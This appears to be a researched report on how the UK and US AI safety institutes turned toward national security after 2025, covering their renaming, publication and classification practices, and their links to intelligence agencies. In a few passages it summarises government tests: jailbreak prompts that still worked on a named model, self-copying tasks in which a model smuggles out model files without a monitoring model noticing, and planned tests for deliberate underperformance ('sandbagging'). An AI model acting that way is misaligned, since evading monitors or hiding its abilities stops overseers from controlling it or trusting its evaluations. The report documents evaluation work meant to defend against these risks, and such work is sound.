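# The AI safety institutes' turn to security since 2025: classification, publication and intelligence ties

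## The institutes before 2025 and their existing security work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Both opened in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. The British government renamed its institute in February 2025. The US Commerce Department reorganized and renamed its own in June 2025, and renamed it again in autumn 2026. With the 2025 name changes, both governments put more weight on national security and less on the wider range of harms that "safety" had covered.

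Researchers outside government worried that a testing body that presents its work as security might classify more of it, publish less and move closer to the intelligence agencies. Judging whether that happened requires knowing how open the two institutes were beforehand, and they were less open than their original names suggest. The head of Britain's signals intelligence agency was advising the British body before it was called an institute, and by November 2024 the US institute was chairing a task force that included the National Security Agency (NSA).

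### Two civilian bodies without legal powers

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. On 26 October 2023, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute, the technology secretary told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). The institute launched on 2 November, during the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It kept the taskforce's researchers, advisory board and chair, Ian Hogarth, and stayed inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a civilian ministry.

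The US institute had a similar home. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to write guidelines and benchmarks for harmful AI capabilities, of which NIST gives cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. Days later, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute's parent agency was therefore responsible from the start for work on two of the subjects that security officials care about most.

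Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), the UK institute's founding paper, conceded that the work would depend on access to the most advanced systems. Companies had promised the taskforce priority access, but DSIT said only that it would seek the same for the institute. At Bletchley, nine leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, according to *AI Safety Institute* by the institute's chair, Hogarth (2024). The US institute's testing was also voluntary. This dependence matters for publication because a company that thought its secrets were unsafe with the testers could stop cooperating.

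This cooperation mainly produces pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's abilities and safeguards before public release. The institutes get access for a limited period. Staff first run a trial version on practice tasks, read the logs for faults that might make the model look weaker than it is, and adjust the prompts and software. They then run the full set, write up the findings and share them with the developer. Neither institute certifies a model as safe, and the developer decides whether to release it.

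### Security advisers from the start

When the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report, in September 2023, it named seven advisers, and three of them came from the national security side of government:

- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security
- Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security

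The other four were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the physician Helen Stokes-Lampard, and Matt Clifford, who was helping to organize the Bletchley summit for Sunak. The seats were advisory, and Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. Still, the connection reached the top of the intelligence community, and it lasted at least until May 2024, when Hogarth thanked Keast-Butler and Collins by name in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

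The senior recruits the institute announced were Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, Jade Leung from OpenAI, and Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal from Oxford. These announcements prove little about whether other staff came from intelligence agencies, since governments rarely disclose where their intelligence officers go next. The institute's early outside partners included the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and researchers at RAND, a policy institute with a long history of defense work.

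The founding paper made the security role explicit. DSIT argued that only governments could run evaluations on national security questions, because these require very sensitive knowledge, and said the institute would draw on the expertise of the defence and national security community. The paper also put both "AI safety" and "AI security" in scope. It defined safety as preventing harms from AI of every kind, including deliberate harms, so a terrorist using a chatbot to plan an attack was a safety problem. Security meant protecting AI systems themselves from theft, tampering and disruption. In the institute's 2025 name, "security" has a different and much broader meaning, and a good part of what it now covers was in the institute's remit from the start.

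Close ties to the intelligence agencies did not always reduce what governments published. Just before the Bletchley summit, the British government released a discussion paper on AI risks that included previously classified information and an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Hogarth called this an unusual decision. Officials made the secret material public to persuade other governments that the risks deserved attention.

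### Why a result may stay unseen

A government tester can have at least three reasons for not publishing a finding. Outsiders can easily confuse these reasons because each leaves the same gap in the published record.

**Classification** is a formal marking with legal force, applied when an official decides that disclosing information would damage national security. Only people with the right clearance may then see the information, and the need-to-know rule limits even them to what their own task requires, so a cleared biologist has no general right to read a cyber report. US law goes further for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, much information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, which makes it hard to test a model's nuclear knowledge openly.

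**An information hazard** is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and it needs no government stamp. A university lab that discovers a simpler way to make a toxin faces the same problem as a ministry does. An institute that withholds a finding for this reason is using its own judgment, and it can change its mind, publish a summary, or show the details to a few outside experts who hold no clearance. (How the institutes grade biological results for release is a subject of its own.)

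**Commercial confidentiality** protects the developer's trade secrets, which include a model's abilities before release and many details of how its safeguards work. The developer largely controls what stays confidential through the terms on which it grants access. Some of these secrets lose their value when the model goes on sale.

Testers also keep some of their test tasks private. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them, and published questions end up in training data even if no developer intends it.

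The people who work in and around the institutes approach these choices differently. Academic scientists expect to publish methods and data so that others can check them, and they give little weight to findings that nobody can check. AI-safety researchers mostly share that view but make exceptions for findings such as a prompt that reliably breaks a model's safeguards, which they often report to the developer first. Security officials keep information restricted until someone shows a reason to release it.

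The case for openness is strong in this field because the science is young. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that publishing the methods of chemical and biological tests builds public trust and lets third parties review the evaluations. Security officials can answer that publishing these methods may itself be dangerous, because the questions that separate a harmless model from a harmful one also show an attacker what they need to know.

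### The British institute's first rules on publication

UK AISI set out its policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* in February 2024, a year before it changed its name. It said that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. These three categories correspond roughly to the three reasons above. The institute did not promise in the policy to say which category applied in a given case.

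UK AISI applied the policy in its first published results, three months later. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covered five language models already in public use. The institute had asked them more than 600 privately written chemistry and biology questions, and most of the models did about as well as human experts with doctorates or relevant work experience. It also tried to break the models' safeguards. With the institute's own attacks, every model it tested this way complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

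The institute published those findings with charts, error analysis and a description of how it graded the answers. It identified the models only by the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and withheld the private questions and the wording of its attacks. The developers received detailed findings on their own models. For future work, the institute was bringing in national security experts from government to help with cyber tests, and other government experts to directly assess the dangerous capabilities that mattered most to national security. It was also setting up a panel of outside peer reviewers.

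In the same month, UK AISI released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use for free. It also mentioned that it had already tested one frontier model before the model's release, but said only that it would share more about that test in due course. In 2024 the institute thus shared its tools openly, partly disclosed its results on models already in use, and said almost nothing about models still in development.

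Staffing rules also indicate how closely the institute worked with secret material. UK AISI's advertisement *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models*, published before the renaming, reserved the post for British nationals and required Developed Vetting, the clearance for people who regularly handle top secret material. The successful candidate would build relationships across government, "including the national security community." The institute's ordinary posts required only a baseline check, with a preference for people eligible for mid-level clearance. Biology and chemistry were therefore the most closed part of the institute before the renaming. A later advertisement under the new name, *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, has the same vetting rule, so the rule is poor evidence of a change in 2025.

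### The US memorandum and the TRAINS Taskforce

In the United States, the link between the institute and the security agencies became more formal on 24 October 2024, when President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes that the memorandum ran to nearly 40 pages and that his executive order of the previous year had called for it. Its section on safety divided model testing by secrecy as well as by subject. The White House (2024) made the US institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers and gave it the voluntary, unclassified tests, while other agencies were to build up the classified ones.

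| Body | Task | Classified? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Test at least two frontier models before release, for cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks | No | April 2025 |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Build capacity for rapid tests of offensive cyber abilities | Yes | February 2025 |
| Energy Department, mainly through its nuclear security agency | Seek to build capacity for tests of nuclear and radiological risks | Both kinds | February 2025 |
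| Energy, Homeland Security and the US institute | Draw up a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | Yes | May 2025 |
| Energy Department | Start a pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests | Yes | July 2025 |

Despite this division, the US institute was to help plan the classified chemical and biological tests, and the NSA was to coordinate with it in developing cyber tests. Any agency that tested a model had to send the institute its results within 30 days, as far as the protections for classified information allowed. The government would also warn developers through the institute if a model could seriously harm public safety. A civilian standards body was thus central to a system whose most sensitive parts were classified. The US center itself began classified testing later, under agreements made in 2026.

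The memorandum also required the institute to share what it found before a model's release with the President's national security adviser, the developer and, where appropriate, other agencies. At least once a year, the institute had to send the President a summary of its assessments. The safety section did not require it to publish the findings or the summary. The US institute chose to publish test reports, and a later administration could stop publishing them without breaking any rule in the memorandum.

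The memorandum's safety section covered more than security. The institute's tests were also to cover, as appropriate, risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights, and its guidance for developers was to address the harassment and impersonation of individuals. Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025, so the memorandum is weak evidence of what the agencies later built, though it is good evidence of what the government planned in 2024.

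One piece was in place within a month. On 20 November 2024 the US institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes it as putting the memorandum's whole-of-government approach into operation. The first members from outside the Commerce Department were:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
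- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the National Institutes of Health

The members were to develop new tests and benchmarks together, jointly assess national security risks, and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts play the attacker. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The laboratories brought facilities and staff that a standards agency lacks. One of the ten, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, confirmed its membership in December and described the work as addressing national security concerns (PNNL, 2024). The taskforce continued after the change of administration, and by May 2026, according to NIST, it had participants from more than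 ten agencies.

The taskforce's existence and list of members were public, but the announcement did not commit it to publishing its assessments.

### The joint test reports of late 2024

The best evidence of how the institutes handled publication before the renamings is two long technical reports they wrote together. The first, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appeared on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release. The second, on OpenAI's o1, followed in December. Each institute ran its own tests and shared its first findings with the developer before the model was released.

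The Claude report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) is detailed and covers biology, cyber abilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. UK AISI set 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private. Given ten attempts at each, the model solved 90% of those at the level of a technically skilled non-expert and 36% of those at the next level, that of an apprentice in the field. US AISI used 40 public challenges from the Cybench benchmark, and the model solved 32.5%, slightly fewer than the best model in the comparison.

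Some of the findings were unflattering to Anthropic. An attack prompt that the British institute had written for the older version of Claude still worked on the new one. The new model complied with 77.8% of the requests in a public set of harmful questions when testers tried once, and with 97.8% when they tried five times. The British institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. It is unclear what commercial confidentiality covered, but it did not prevent two governments from publishing these findings about a named product within a month of its launch.

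They gave the attacks labels such as "Known Attack #1" and withheld the text, plainly to limit an information hazard. They also withheld the private hacking tasks, apart from short descriptions of a few, and a set of 115 questions on criminal activity. The British institute had written those questions in consultation with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and counter-terrorism. Other gaps had nothing to do with secrecy. For example, the British testers reported no results on social engineering because they did not assess it.

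The institutes restricted their biology results the most. The US institute published its scores on a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. Without software tools, the model scored well below human experts on most question types. With tools, it slightly outperformed them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The institutes said these tests covered only practical research tasks and did not examine knowledge of biological weapons. The British institute also ran biology tests, but disclosed only that it was not publishing its findings "at this time."

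The o1 report repeats that sentence, again without giving a reason. The findings may have been classified, hazardous or covered by an understanding with the company, and a reader cannot tell which. In May 2024 the British institute had published biology scores without naming the models they belonged to. It did name the models in November and December, but withheld their scores. The public therefore could not learn on either occasion how a particular product had done on the British government's biology tests.

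Specialists from the NSA and CISA joined the US institute's staff in reading transcripts of o1's hacking attempts (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and on what the model's strengths and weaknesses would mean for real operations. The report's US cyber results include success rates for every task and model, but not the reviewers' opinions. The o1 model solved 45% of the 40 challenges, compared with 35% for the next-best model.

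## February 2025: the UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, announced that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He was speaking at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political leaders and defence officials. Three days earlier the AI Action Summit, the latest in the series that began at Bletchley, had ended in Paris. The institute kept its initials and stayed within DSIT, Kyle's ministry, with Ian Hogarth still its chair.

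Kyle and his ministry explained the change in four documents. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and the text of Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, came out on the day of the announcement. On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, and he also made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). The four documents differ in wording, most of all on the subjects the institute would not work on.

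### What the government announced

The UK government said the new name would reflect a focus on serious AI risks "with security implications." It gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. Weapons and hacking had been central to the institute's testing since 2023. Child sexual abuse was the newest of these concerns, since DSIT had not listed it among the institute's founding priorities. Earlier in February, the government had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce child sexual abuse images.

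A new criminal misuse team would study crime and security threats with the Home Office and look for ways to stop people from using AI to make child sexual abuse images.

The government also announced in the press release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech." In Munich, Kyle said the institute's scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech" and "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination." He told Onwurah that the institute would not focus on "issues such as" these, and told Parliament that its work "doesn't centre on" them.

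The press release and the letter therefore announce a decision about future work, while the speech and the statement describe what the institute was supposedly already doing. The speech also rules out less, because a researcher can measure whether a chatbot gives richer and poorer users different advice without deciding which differences are unfair. None of the four versions forbids the institute to study bias, but together they signalled to staff and outside researchers that they should not expect support for it.

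In his letter, Kyle pointed to two other DSIT programmes that would take up the subject. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports projects to reduce bias and discrimination, and the ministry's work on AI assurance is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. He did not say that either programme would, like the institute, test leading companies' models before release.

The press release also left out the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI, but Kyle said in the speech that the scientists were researching threats to human control and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic." Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, concluded from the announcement that the institute no longer seemed to be working on the subject, which the speech contradicts. Kyle raised it again in the letter and the statement, citing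 a warning in the *International AI Safety Report* that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

### The security partners

The government named three partners from the security side of the state:

- the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation
- the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership of government bodies and universities that assesses how AI affects national security
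- the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the country on cyber defence

Dstl had the most specific task, which was to work with the institute on "dual-use" scientific abilities, which help with both legitimate research and weapons. The NCSC would contribute its expertise on cyber-attacks. The documents do not describe LASR's role.

Some of these ties predated the institute's change of name. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) listed the AI Safety Institute, GCHQ, the NCSC and Dstl among the partners in LASR, a joint national security project, at its launch in November 2024, three months before the institute was renamed.

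It is harder to establish when the institute began working with Dstl. In Munich Kyle said that the institute "will collaborate" with the laboratory, and presented this as a response to risks that needed immediate action. Ten days later he wrote to Onwurah that the two "collaborate closely." Kyle may have presented an existing relationship as new in the speech, or the work may have started quickly. Either way, the announcement made the relationship more prominent and gave it a defined subject.

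The institute had also worked on criminal misuse before it was renamed, consulting the Home Office in 2024 on its test questions about crime. With the renaming, this kind of work got a permanent team, though staffing it took time. The institute was advertising for a criminal misuse researcher by April 2025, and in July it was looking for someone to lead the work, UKTN (2025) reported.

### Whether the work changed

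Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change." Hogarth added that its focus "from the start has been on security." In his statement to Parliament, Kyle said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on."

The institute's early plans included work on bias. When it launched the institute in November 2023, Rishi Sunak's government promised to explore "all the risks," and its first examples were bias and misinformation. In the founding paper, DSIT planned tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias. Meyer noted that the institute also invited grant applications on these subjects.

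For the Bletchley summit, UK AISI repeated an earlier academic study of stereotypes in AI-generated pictures, using newer models, and found that the stereotypes persisted. It also designed an experiment on career advice. The researchers invented profiles of teenagers, varied only the sex or the parents' occupations, and asked a language model to recommend a career. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model suggested diplomacy in 93% of trials when the parents were affluent and 13% when they were less affluent. It suggested becoming a historian in 74% of trials with less affluent parents, compared with 4% with affluent parents.

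However, bias seems to have faded from the institute's plans before Kyle excluded it. When the institute published the career study in February 2024, it said its next work on society would concentrate on psychological effects and on how AI affects what people know and believe. That spring, it still gave "unequal outcomes" as an example of its interests in an advertisement on the recruitment site Jobijoba. In a later advertisement for the Societal Impacts team, online in February 2025, the AI Safety Institute did not list inequality among the core topics, which were criminal activity, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information).

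After the announcement, the AI Security Institute reused that text under its new name but left "AI Safety Institute" in the job description. The same four topics appear in *Research Engineer*, a June 2026 advertisement for the team. Job advertisements are only a rough guide to research, and the topics in these were examples, but the advertisements suggest that Kyle was confirming a narrowing that had already begun.

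The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, is the best evidence on the rest of the remit. The table compares the agenda with the institute's earlier work and with the February announcement.

| Subject | Before the renaming | Announcement, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tested | Named | Included, without details |
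| Cyber-attacks | Tested | Named | Included |
| Fraud and other crime | Some tests | Named, with a new team | A research area of its own |
| Loss of human control | Tested | In the speech but not the press release | Included |
| Manipulation and wider effects on society | Studied | Not named | Two research areas |
| Bias and discrimination | Studied | Excluded | Absent |

The institute continued its work on loss of control with little sign of interruption, although few of the subjects it covered fit an ordinary idea of national security. In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute had advertised for someone to lead tests of whether models could copy themselves or improve themselves without control. By May 2025 the renamed institute had built a set of 50 tasks on self-copying. In one, a model had to smuggle out the files that make up an AI model while finishing a legitimate job, without another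 model detecting it. The institute was also planning tests for "sandbagging," in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation to hide what it can do.

The institute also kept its research on society, contrary to some early press reports. It was studying whether chatbots could deceive people, persuade them or form emotional bonds that left them open to manipulation. Under "societal resilience," which it called a new activity for 2025, it planned to track problems such as overreliance on AI, labour market disruption and instability caused by many AI agents interacting.

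The work on crime followed the pattern of the earlier Home Office questions. Staff wrote openly harmful and ambiguous requests for technical help with crimes, then reworded them to make a larger set. They put these to a range of models and had another model grade each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that this measured only whether a model complied with a single written request. The test did not show whether the answer would make someone a more effective criminal, so the team planned experiments comparing people using AI with people using only internet search.

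Kyle's claim is therefore mostly right about the testing programme, since the laboratory work that existed at the end of 2024 continued and the crime work grew. It is wrong about the remit, which no longer included bias in AI, a subject ministers had publicly assigned to the institute in 2023. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections on the day of the announcement.

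### Publication and secrecy

None of the four documents announced a change in classification or publication rules. Kyle did not mention security clearances, secrecy markings or the institute's policy since February 2024 of publishing a selection of its results.

In the speech, Kyle came close to setting a new rule on publishing test results. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models wherever they came from, including open models, which anyone can download. He then said, "While we can't discuss these results publicly, we will share them with our allies." He did not say whether the reason was classification, dangerous detail, commercial confidentiality or diplomacy.

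Kyle probably meant the sentence narrowly, perhaps only that Britain would not publish its assessments of foreign models. He had opened the speech with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models had recently surprised the industry, and had just contrasted American companies, which he praised on security, with the need to examine models from everywhere. Taken literally, the sentence covers every model the institute tests, and would have ended the kind of public reporting it had done with its American counterpart weeks earlier.

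The later documents do not settle the matter. In the letter, Kyle repeated the instruction to test all models but left out the remark about secrecy. In the statement, he said the institute would share the research with allies and did not mention the public. But in May the institute said it expected to publish results from its self-copying tests soon, which a general ban on publication would not have allowed.

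The AI Security Institute wrote in its research agenda that, because of the sensitivity of the work, "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives." It gave no details of its work on dual-use science, which includes chemistry and biology. But it described its methods and plans for studying cyber misuse at length, and disclosed that it had built more than 80 automated tests in that area.

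Most of this caution predated the new name. In November 2024, *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* said that the institute could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. In 2025 the institute added openly that some research objectives were also off limits. Yet in 2024 it had published a simple measure of progress in biology, which showed that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The comparison is weak evidence that the biology work had become more secret, because an agenda and a set of results are different kinds of document.

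The institute's description of its audience also changed earlier. In its job advertisements of January 2024, the AI Safety Institute promised to "make its work available to the world." By its first anniversary, in November 2024, it defined its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of AI safety. The AI Security Institute's advertisement for a *Criminal Misuse Research Scientist*, from the spring of 2025, gives the same mission, still including the word "safety". The institute had therefore put governments first in its mission statement before Kyle did, although a mission statement does not determine what an organisation publishes.

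The AI Security Institute remained open to staff without security clearance after the renaming. In 2026, it told applicants on its careers page that vetting requirements varied by role, that some roles needed none, and that it could hire people of almost any nationality for technical work.

### Growth, Anthropic and Washington

Economic growth is the government's best documented motive. In January 2025 ministers published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services. Before his Munich speech, Kyle told Axios (2025) that AI was a technology to "supercharge, not suppress." In Munich he argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, so research into serious risks would speed adoption. He also assured companies that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access."

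Kyle also said that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, but he offered no survey or other evidence for this. He gave more support for his third stated reason, the growing threat from criminals and hostile states, citing the institute's own findings on models' scientific knowledge and weak safeguards.

The government announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, in the same press release. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it the day before. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore using AI to improve access to public services and information, and would look at scientific research, support for start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. Anthropic would also continue its research with the institute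 on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding.

This meant DSIT was both testing the company's models and seeking its help as a partner. That could make officials reluctant to publish embarrassing results, though the memorandum contains no terms on publication. Nothing in the documents shows that the agreement influenced the renaming, but announcing the two together let Kyle present security and growth as parts of one policy.

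The new US administration's influence on the name change is an inference. President Trump took office on 20 January and soon revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety," as Axios reported. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

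Journalists soon connected these events with the renaming. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described Britain as reshaping its policy to align better with the United States. Meyer thought the new mission appeared to be part of the same strategy. Neither cited an official who said so. In the four documents, Kyle praised American companies and mentioned allies, but did not give relations with the Trump administration as a reason for the change.

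The evidence of American influence is somewhat better for a related decision, the delay of a planned law to bind companies to their voluntary promises of pre-release testing. In November 2024 the institute had welcomed plans for its own statutory footing. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, recounted that anonymous Labour sources had told *The Guardian* that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. Onwurah had asked the science minister whether American criticism explained the delay. DSIT replied that it still intended to legislate. When an MP asked in July whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems.

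Without the law, the institute had a stronger security mandate but still depended on companies' goodwill to test unreleased models.

A wish to please Washington could explain the timing of the announcement and the decision to single out bias and freedom of speech, both disputed in American politics. It explains the security partnerships less well, because the institute had joined LASR before Trump took office. Kyle's warning about losing control of AI also did not fit Vance's message in Paris. Nor was Britain copying an American change of name. Some members of Congress wanted to replace the US AI Safety Institute with a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability," but it kept its original name until June.

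## June 2025: the US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that he was turning the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name included neither "safety" nor "security", although most of the tasks he gave the center concerned security threats. By then the institute had lost its director, many of its staff had reason to fear for their jobs, and its parent agency had rewritten the terms for its outside partners.

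### The months before

When Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January, he left the institute in place. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already resigned to run a private standards organization. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving, and none of the institute's staff traveled with the US delegation to the Paris summit that month.

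On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). The cuts would target employees on probation, typically those in their first year. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was barely a year old. By March NIST had lost dozens of employees, but the press reports gave no figure for the institute.

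At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach to AI, modeled on the agency's voluntary cybersecurity standards. He also said America should set standards so that "the world heeds our standards," an aim he repeated in June.

In early March NIST sent a new research agreement to the institute's consortium, a group of more than 280 companies, universities and nonprofits. WIRED described the changes in an article that also ran in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. NIST had dropped "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It had also removed work on labeling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from. It instead asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias," and asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand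 America's global AI position."

Some retellings made the change sound broader than WIRED had reported. WIRED wrote that NIST had removed the three terms from its own agreement, but Biometric Update wrote that NIST had instructed partner scientists to remove all references to them from their objectives. The new language echoed Trump's January order, which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." Stella Biderman, who heads the nonprofit Eleuther, a consortium member, told WIRED that the changes came more or less straight from the White House. WIRED could not establish who had drafted them or whether they would much affect the research. The consortium kept "safety" in its name until May 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

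When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, US officials had no independent analysis of what the model could do. This gave them a different reason to want government testers. In testimony to the House science committee, Fist argued that the government's first reaction had relied entirely on DeepSeek's own account, and called for a dedicated team to analyze foreign models and chips.

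### Lutnick's six tasks

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out six tasks for the center. The center would stay inside NIST and act as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI, much the same role that Biden's October 2024 memorandum had given the institute.

The center's first task was to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST has done this kind of work in other fields for decades.

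The second task was the closest to the institute's existing work. The center would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security. The institute had signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The center later renegotiated these agreements.

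In these tests the center was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Lutnick did not define "demonstrable," but the word suggests a contrast with speculative dangers, above all the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI. His list supports that reading because it leaves out autonomy, which Biden had told the institute to test for along with cyber, biological and chemical risks. But "such as" left the center free to add subjects, and laboratory tests can demonstrate some kinds of autonomy, as the British institute's self-copying tasks do.

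Lutnick also left out the privacy, civil rights and harassment issues in Biden's memorandum, without excluding them openly as Kyle had excluded bias.

Two more tasks concerned foreign systems. This was a large addition, since the body's long test reports had covered only American models. The center would compare American and adversary AI, track how widely people were adopting foreign systems, and assess the state of international competition. It would also look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a system misbehave.

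The fifth task was to develop and carry out evaluations with other parts of government. Lutnick named the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the Intelligence Community (the country's 18 intelligence organizations). The three departments and the NSA already belonged to the TRAINS Taskforce. Lutnick went beyond the taskforce's membership by including the intelligence agencies as a group, but this is evidence only of intent, as he announced no new exchange of staff or data.

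Finally, the center would represent American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards. This is a job for trade officials rather than testers, and it gave the center a stake in the commercial success of the companies whose models it tested.

Lutnick called the center's evaluations unclassified, which kept the division of labor in Biden's memorandum. But he gave no instruction about publishing the results, leaving the center and his department to decide whether to release them.

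### National-security tests without regulation

Lutnick explained the reorganization in three sentences that are hard to reconcile. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." He also promised that the center would ensure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards." The next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory."

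The first and last sentences can both be true if Lutnick was objecting to binding rules and promising voluntary tests. He named no regulation, but his most likely target is Biden's 2023 order, which had required companies to share safety data on their most advanced systems with the government. The order based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. A critic could fairly call the requirement regulation in the name of national security, but not the institute's tests, which were voluntary.

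The bigger difficulty is that Lutnick used "standards" in consecutive sentences for both what innovators will escape and what AI systems must meet. He did not say what the national-security standards were, who would set them, or what would happen if a company's model fell short. The administration set no formal threshold for any of these risks until Executive Order 14409, a year later.

### Security or industry

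Early observers interpreted the change differently. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described a pivot to "national security and deregulation," while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Britain had changed its own institute four months earlier, and both governments said they wanted economic growth and protection from serious threats.

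| | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New name | "Security" replaces "Safety" | "Standards and Innovation" replaces "Safety" |
| Home | Stays in DSIT | Stays in NIST |
| Threats named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; adversaries' AI |
| Loss of human control | In Kyle's speech, letter and statement | Not named |
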